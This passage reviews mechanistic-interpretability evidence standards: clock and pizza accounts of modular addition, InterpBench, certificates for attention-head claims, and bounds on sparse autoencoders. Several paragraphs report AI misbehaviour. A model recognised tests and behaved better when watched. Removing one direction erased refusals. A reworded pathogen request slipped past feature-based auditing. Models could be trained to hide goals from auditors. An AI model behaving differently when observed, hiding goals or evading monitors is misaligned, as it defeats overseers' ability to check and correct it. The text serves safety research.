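Replacing ReLU with absolute value can reduce the loss whether or not a network uses cosets. ReLU(s) equals s/2 + |s|/2, so in any network where the s/2 parts cancel out, using |s| instead doubles the useful signal. The replacement reduced the loss on permutations from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, and Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix account did not predict this. But it also reduced the loss on addition modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045.

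The coset paper's predictions were correct, and any of them could have failed. They were still weak evidence, because other algorithms make the same predictions. Researchers can discover this kind of weakness with little effort by repeating an experiment on a network for which the claim is certainly false.

More recent work supports what the accounts have in common but doesn't show which one is correct. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses training mathematically and links what individual neurons learn to the group's representations. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated before training which part of the input space a network would come to use. For permutations of five objects, this part has 16 of the space's 120 dimensions and belongs to one of the two representations with 4 × 4 matrices.

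When the researchers confined networks to those 16 dimensions, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. Moving a network's embeddings towards the predicted dimensions during training also made it generalise sooner, while a control move of the same size towards random dimensions had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that the predicted dimensions matter. But all three accounts of the permutation networks use these dimensions, so the experiment can't show what the neurons do with them.

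Jeong and colleagues also report that networks deprived of the predicted dimensions never exceeded an accuracy limit calculated in advance. They proved that this limit applies to every possible network, so the result is not evidence about the mechanism.

### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute arose over modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn at least two different algorithms for it. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, because it adds two angles the way one adds hours on a clock face, and "pizza" for the other.

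Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The pizza algorithm then takes the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice it falls in. The two algorithms give different logits for a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, so the signal is weak when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For example, 20 + 20 and 33 + 7 both equal 40 in addition modulo 59. At w = 2π × 17/59, one of the frequencies that Zhong and colleagues found, the clock algorithm produces equally strong signals for both sums, but the pizza algorithm's signal for 33 + 7 is only about 3% as strong as for 20 + 20. A network using the pizza algorithm therefore needs other frequencies to answer reliably.

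Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one that always pays equal attention to both numbers. Two measurements separated them:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses should be identical. The clock algorithm multiplies parts of one embedding by parts of the other, so they should usually differ. The score was 99.4% with equal attention and 33.4% with ordinary attention.
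- **Distance irrelevance** measures how little the right answer's logit depends on a − b. It is low for the pizza algorithm and high for the clock. The score was 0.17 with equal attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

They also isolated single frequencies in the equal-attention network and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have taken 75% as support for it and blamed the rest on noise.

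The measurements are less useful when neither account fits. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention between the two extremes, and some seemed to combine both algorithms. Only about 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and they left the rest for future work. The extra factor isn't always a reliable sign either, because the network that Yip and colleagues studied had equal attention but largely compensated for the factor.

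### A common account of modular addition

McCracken and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more general algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, one can identify a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers with no common factor. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and only one number is in both cosets.

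A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version. With a modulus of 66, a wave that repeats every six numbers has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form a coset. With a modulus of 67, the waves don't repeat exactly before 67, but each wave still has similar values at certain groups of numbers. The researchers call these groups approximate cosets. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such group, and several frequencies together single out the right answer.

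They tested ordinary MLPs and both kinds of transformer, with up to four layers. The inputs to first-layer neurons closely matched a wave in a plus a wave in b, and many networks stayed perfectly accurate when these waves replaced the neurons' actual inputs. Networks that added modulo 66 tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

The common account describes the networks in less detail than the clock or the pizza does. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. This is a reasonable way to resolve the dispute, but it makes the claim easier to satisfy, and a test that both the clock and the pizza would pass can't show which of them a network uses.

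Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made a more specific claim, that the clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. They modelled the input to each first-layer neuron as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that the network learns. They proved that if φ = ψ in every neuron, the inputs to all the neurons with the same frequency lie on a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two shifts are independent, the inputs lie on a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. In neither case do they lie on the circle that the clock algorithm would produce.

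The researchers examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled a clock and the other a pizza. Both contained the disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of other networks, transformers with ordinary attention and those with equal attention had almost the same distribution of shifts. The method clearly separated these networks from an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side and forms a torus, so it could detect a real difference.

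This is strong evidence against the version of the clock in which attention adds the angles before the MLP. It does not by itself explain why the two published networks scored so differently on gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Ordinary attention may change how the network weights the two numbers without adding their angles. The earlier measurements compare the network's outputs and their response to changes in the embeddings, while the newer ones compare the inputs to one layer, so two networks can match on one set of measurements and differ on the other.

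For the network that adds modulo 113, the dispute mainly affects the second step of the claimed algorithm, in which the network combines the two angles. Removing a frequency would damage the network's performance whether it used the clock or the pizza algorithm, so the ablations by Nanda and colleagues can't show which one it uses.

### Networks with a known algorithm

If nobody knows which algorithm a network runs, a disagreement between two tests doesn't show which test is wrong. One solution is to build the network from a program. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, translates programs in the language RASP into transformer weights, so the programmer knows what each part of the resulting network does.

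Researchers have already used such networks to check their tests. Miller and colleagues used one to expose a weakness in resampling, and Shi and colleagues used two compiled circuits to confirm that a correct claim can pass their statistical tests.

But compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, note that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that, unlike many trained networks, it doesn't store several features in the same set of neurons. A method might find the right circuit simply because everything outside it is zero.

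InterpBench contains 86 transformers, each trained to follow a known circuit. Eighty-five follow programs compiled with Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small. During training, the researchers swapped in values from another input at matching places in the program and the network, and penalised the network when its output differed from the program's.

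They found that this is not enough, because a network can respond correctly to every swap of the program's variables while other parts of the network also affect its output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2. A network could store 3x + 2 in one neuron, x in a second and −x in a third, and output their sum. The last two normally cancel, so swapping in the first neuron's value from another input always gives the predicted result. But if the input is 1, replacing only the second neuron's value with its value for the input 4 changes the output from 5 to 8. Interchange accuracy for the first neuron is therefore 100%, even though the claim that nothing else contributes to the output is false.

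To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped parts that have no role in the program, and added a second penalty for any change this caused in the answer. They trained the main 16 networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result on all the validation data. In networks trained without the second penalty, some parts outside the circuit had large effects on the output.

They then used these 16 networks to compare five automated circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that have little effect, clearly outperformed a method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits that researchers had identified by hand gave a much less clear result. A fast method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a refined version of it was about as good as ACDC.

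To check whether the InterpBench networks were realistic, Gupta and colleagues removed the parts that ACDC had rejected and measured how accuracy changed. On 11 tasks, the changes in accuracy for ordinary trained networks were consistently closer to those for the InterpBench networks than to those for compiled networks.

### Measuring how often false claims pass

A ranking of circuit-finding methods shows which method recovers the most of a known circuit. It does not directly show how often a researcher's test would accept a false algorithm. To measure that, someone could take each known network and write several false claims about it, such as:

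- a different program with the same outputs, like Right for a network that runs Left
- the right program with a variable assigned to the wrong activations
- the right program with a second mechanism left out

A test's false-positive rate is the share of false claims that pass it. If someone tested one false claim on each of the 85 Tracr-based networks and every claim failed, the false-positive rate for similar claims would be below about 3/85, or 3.5%, with 95% confidence.

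The false-positive rate would depend heavily on how researchers carry out a test. Interchange interventions accepted a false claim when Sutter and colleagues used a very flexible alignment map, but rejected one when Geiger and colleagues used a rotation. A single rate for interchange interventions would therefore mean little unless researchers also reported the class of maps and the kind of false claim.

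Networks with known algorithms are also imperfect substitutes for ordinary ones. The InterpBench networks are small, and nearly all perform a single task. The researchers know which attention heads and MLPs carry each variable, but not how the neurons inside them compute it. Parts outside the circuit can add a constant to the output, and may affect it in other ways on inputs unlike the training data.

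Using these networks to evaluate swap tests is also somewhat circular, because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks to pass swap tests and used swap tests to confirm that they had the right circuit. The networks are therefore a poor check on whether swap tests reliably identify a true algorithm, though they are a fair test of ablation or of a method that analyses the weights.

Finally, a network trained to follow a chosen program is likely to follow it more closely than an ordinary network follows any program. A strict test could therefore accept every true claim about the InterpBench networks and still reject the best available description of an ordinary network. The networks that multiply permutations are more natural test cases because their training didn't specify an algorithm, but even after three papers, a detailed account fits only about 55% of them.

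## How much error, on which inputs, and at what cost?

Two researchers can agree on the algorithm and the test but disagree about what score is good enough. One may accept a claim that holds on average over typical inputs, while the other may want it to hold on every input in the domain, including inputs chosen to break it. Nobody can meet the stricter standard for a large language model by testing every possible text, and existing proofs cover only small networks or small parts of larger ones.

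If a claim about a model holds on 99.9% of requests and the model receives a million requests a day, the claim fails about 1,000 times a day. Those failures may be harmless, or they may be the cases that worry an auditor.

### What a finite experiment can certify

He et al. calculated how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. Their theory concerns certificates, which are rules for deciding, after each experiment, whether to stop and assert the claim. A certificate must keep the chance of asserting a false claim at or below a chosen level α, usually 5%, whatever the network's real mechanism is and however long the testing goes on.

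Many different mechanisms would make a claim false. Some would give results very unlike the real network's, and a few experiments can rule them out. Others would give almost the same results, and ruling them out takes much longer. The information distance, written D*, is the average evidence per experiment against the hardest of these mechanisms to rule out, if the researcher uses the best mix of experiments. He and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a claim when D* is zero. When D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs an average of at least

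ln(1/α) / D*

experiments. They also prove that researchers can get close to this minimum when α is very small, even if they know nothing about the mechanism in advance.

D* depends on which parts of the network the researcher can observe or change. If the researcher can only supply inputs and read outputs, D* is zero for the claim that the network runs Left rather than Right, so running more tests adds no evidence.

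He and colleagues built a less obvious pair from noisy units that are either on or off. In one network, four units feed into one another, while in the other, information flows only one way along a chain. If a researcher sets the input and reads the output two updates later, the two networks respond with exactly the same probabilities. Recording one unit in between gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. Behaviour can therefore be useless as evidence about mechanism even if nobody has trained the system to hide anything.

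### The cost of a claim about attention heads

The theory gives definite numbers for a common kind of claim, that some set of at most k attention heads carries a model's answer. He and colleagues test a set of heads with interchange interventions at the last token, between two prompts with different right answers, such as two sentences from the indirect-object task that repeat different names. A swap succeeds if the model now prefers the answer to the prompt that supplied the heads' outputs. A set of heads suffices if its success rate μ is above a threshold τ, for example 90%. For this claim,

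D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

where μ is the success rate of the best set.

One of the models they tested was the version of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, that has half a billion parameters. When it recalled the capitals of countries, a set of three heads had a success rate of 97.3%. With a threshold of 90%,

D* = 0.973 × ln(0.973/0.9) + 0.027 × ln(0.027/0.1) ≈ 0.0405

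With α at 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, so the minimum is about 3.0/0.0405, or 74 interventions. The actual certificate took 100.

On the same task, the best set in a smaller model, SmolLM2, had a success rate of 90.7%, just above the threshold. D* fell to about 0.00028, which raised the minimum to about 10,800 interventions, and the certificate took 14,093. The margin was about a tenth of the larger model's, and the minimum number of interventions was roughly 150 times as high. Close to the threshold, halving the margin roughly quadruples the minimum number of interventions needed to certify a claim.

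The number of interventions needed to test a claim depends on its wording as well as the margin. Showing that some set of three heads suffices takes only one successful set, while showing that no smaller set suffices requires evidence against every smaller set. The minimum number of interventions for the second claim is therefore the sum of those needed to rule out each smaller set. The Qwen2.5 model has 336 heads, which form 56,280 pairs. He et al. needed 800 interventions to certify that no single head suffices and 114,148 to certify that no pair does. The second figure is only about two interventions per pair, because most pairs fail badly, but it is more than a thousand times the number needed to show that three heads suffice.

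### Audits of seven language models

He and colleagues applied this method to seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks: identifying indirect objects, recalling capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. They searched for promising sets of heads, estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot study, and wrote down each claim and the number of interventions they expected it to need before starting the final test. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within their 80% prediction interval in 89% of cases.

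The high success rate partly reflects how the researchers chose the claims. They registered a claim only if the pilot suggested it was true, and they ran a certificate only if they expected it to stay within budget. The search and the pilot also took about 8 million interventions, compared with 340,000 for the certificates. The audits therefore show that researchers can confirm a good guess with far fewer interventions than they used to find it.

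The usual practice is less reliable. Researchers often test candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and accept a claim if the best score is above the threshold. He and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small and five similar models, using claims that overstated the true success rate by half a percentage point. The usual method accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The cause is sampling error. A set of heads with a true success rate of 89.5% will succeed on 91 or more prompts out of 100 more than a third of the time. In 3,600 audits of such claims, no certificate contained a false one.

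Near-misses like these are common because the best set of heads changes during training. In one training run of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on the indirect-object task stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 on. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set the researchers found changed size twelve times, ranging from one head to five. A certificate for one saved copy of a model can therefore be wrong about a copy saved slightly later, even if the two perform equally well.

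The claims in these audits cover much less than a full algorithm. They establish that certain heads carry the answer at the last token of a prompt while the rest of the model keeps running, but not what the heads compute or how earlier layers work out the answer. The prompts also come from fixed templates, and a 90% threshold allows the swap to fail on up to a tenth of them. Of the five meanings of "implements", such a certificate supports the first, that a component matters, and part of the third, that an internal variable is present and used.

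The same method could certify more detailed claims, since it needs only a series of successes and failures. Suppose a network runs Left, and swapping in the stored value of a + b always gives the predicted sum. Certifying that such swaps succeed more than 99% of the time would take at least 298 interventions, and raising the threshold to 99.99% would take about 30,000. The method can't certify a 100% success rate, because a network that fails on one input in a trillion would make the claim false while producing almost identical results, so D* is zero.

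### Worst-case bounds on a model's stand-ins

Many explanations of large language models describe a second network trained to imitate part of the model. This replacement network has many internal units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's activations at one layer, and a transcoder reproduces the output of one MLP from the MLP's input. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. The labels are informative about the original model only if the replacement network imitates it closely.

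Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these explanations hold when a sentence is reworded. They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced every content word before a target word, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after. The table gives the overlap, averaged over layers, for the most damaging rewordings they found. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means the lists contain the same features.

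| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
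| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means that about five of the 20 features stayed on the list. In one example, slightly rewording a request about culturing a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the labels would have blocked the original request and approved the reworded one.

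Unstable features don't prove that the replacement network is wrong, because the model itself may process the two sentences differently. Ladner and Althoff found that changing one word altered the model's own next-token prediction 21% of the time. Dictionary synonyms can also differ in meaning in context. Stability doesn't prove that the replacement network imitates the model well either, since a network that showed the same features for every input would be perfectly stable but useless to an auditor.

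So they also measured the imitation directly. For a transcoder T that replaces an MLP, they tried to prove that

|MLP(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ

for every activation vector h in a region around a sentence and its rewordings, where the bars stand for the largest difference in any entry. This is the equivalence within a tolerance that engineers check when they compress a network. The researchers searched for the smallest δ that their verifier could prove, and used attacks to find out how large the difference could really get.

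In GPT-2's first layer, the proved limit for the sparse autoencoder was typically below 1, which is about as much as rewording a sentence can change the model's own activations. In later layers, both the limits and the differences found by attacks were larger, so the weaker results there don't come only from a weak verifier. Retraining one autoencoder with the proved limit as part of its objective reduced that limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed active under every change in the region.

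These proofs cover one layer at a time. Existing verifiers can't follow a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built each region from activations they sampled at that layer. To connect the layers, they would have to show that every possible output of one block lies inside the region they checked for the next block. For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, the region was about five times too small. Even if a replacement network imitated every layer perfectly, it might have no feature for something dangerous that the model represents.

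### What a report should state

If proof is impractical, readers need enough information to judge the evidence they have. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes comparing each positive result with a control experiment that is as similar as possible but contains no information about the variable in question. Eftekharizadeh studied whether a language model explaining its answer reuses the information that produced that answer.

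The experiments used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence claiming that an expert favours a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. A model might still use the cue internally when it writes the explanation. Three common kinds of evidence seem able to show this, but each could have another cause.

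| Evidence | Another possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for writing any text | Components of the same type, layer and general importance |
| Copying activations into the explanation run changes the output | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from runs with a different cue or no cue |
| A direction in the activations predicts the cue | The information is present but not used | A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels |

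In the strongest case, a direction predicted the cue very accurately, and changing the activations along it had a much larger effect than doing so along a comparable random direction. Many studies would have stopped there, but Eftekharizadeh also shuffled the cue labels and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. This direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so most of that effect had nothing to do with which option the cue named. None of the results in the three main models passed its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts.

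Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments did not show that the explanations use the cue, since a model could use it through an untested pathway. The same control would suit claims about algorithms. A researcher who fits an alignment map for a + b could fit a second map to shuffled values of a + b and report how much better the first one performs.

Hu and colleagues propose a sequence of questions for getting from a measurement to a mechanism. Researchers should first ask how much a result depends on the way they measured it. They should then ask whether they are studying the right kind of object, whether the network uses the information they found, what operation each part performs, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in other conditions or in other trained networks. The answer to the last question may make them reconsider their choice of object. In the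 networks that add modulo 113, for example, the frequencies differ between training runs, so an explanation that covers all the runs has to be more general than a list of frequencies.

Finding out how parts depend on one another often requires several interventions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement through a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one half could not have shown.

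*FlyHack*, a study of a network wired like a fly's visual system, shows why a report should state the type of intervention. It used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, then compared the estimates with the results of ablating every connection. The rank correlation was 0.87 when the estimates assumed the same replacement value as the ablations, but 0.13 when the estimates assumed that each connection was set to zero and the ablations used an average.

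### Partial evidence or full understanding

Some researchers argue that these standards matter less than whether a result is useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations linked to this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and their understanding of the model was very incomplete.

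The DeepMind team also describes a problem with measuring error for its own sake. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders more accurate without knowing how accurate they needed to be or what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. The team now wants researchers to judge all interpretability work, including attempts at full reverse-engineering, by how well it does on practical tasks.

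Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of how models work, but it now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read a model's output may miss more of its problems.

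*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for full understanding. It compares partial methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it seems to work, which leaves no way to tell when the fix will stop working. Future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so the author wants to know why a safety method works, because that knowledge is more likely to carry over. The author acknowledges that this goal is far off and that every existing method scores zero by the strictest measures they can think of.

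One commenter on the essay argues that the goal is unattainable even if people only have to answer one question at a time, because they would still need to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. Another defends the ambitious approach, arguing that optimising against a partial signal encourages models to hide what the signal detects. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that if interpretability methods must compete with simpler ones on practical tasks, researchers will keep the methods that score well, whether or not they produce any understanding.

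The distinction between "some set suffices" and "no smaller set does" helps explain why both sides have a point. To show that a model sometimes misbehaves, researchers need only one convincing example, however little they understood when they found it. He et al. certified a practical claim of this kind in five models, using 120 to 200 interventions per model. Removing a single direction from a model's activations cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism is harder, because researchers would have to rule out every possible one and nobody can list them all.

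The ambitious position still goes too far if it requires a complete explanation for every safety assurance. A reliable limit on how often a system causes serious harm could be enough, even if nobody knew every step of its calculations. But partial evidence doesn't yet provide such a limit for unsampled inputs. Useful results also need controls. The DeepMind team itself warns that researchers who suppress a model's awareness of being tested must check that any change in behaviour is not a side effect of the intervention.

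### Matching the evidence to the use

A developer who changes a network to remove an unwanted behaviour can test the change on new prompts, check for side effects and compare it with simpler methods such as retraining. If the change works better than those methods, an incomplete explanation is good enough for this purpose, because the developer can measure the result directly.

An operator who wants to use internal activations to monitor ordinary requests needs evidence from requests like those the model will receive, and should choose an acceptable error rate before testing. A certificate can then show whether the monitor meets that rate, and a pilot study can predict the cost. The operator would have to repeat the test after further training, since the mechanism can change while performance stays the same.

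Good behaviour is hardest to assure when someone is trying to make a model misbehave, or when the model behaves differently if it recognises a test. No random sample represents the inputs in these cases. Developers would need a proof or some other argument that covers untested inputs, and nobody has one for large language models.

Experiments can show how much risk partial methods leave. Researchers can train hidden goals into models and ask a second team, which doesn't know the goals, to find them. They should also train some of the models to hide their goals from the second team's methods. If a full analysis of small models found goals that partial methods missed, that would be strong evidence for the ambitious approach. If partial methods found every goal, the case for waiting for full understanding would be weaker. But a team that found all of 60 hidden goals could only be 95% confident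 that it would miss no more than about 5% of goals like those in the test.
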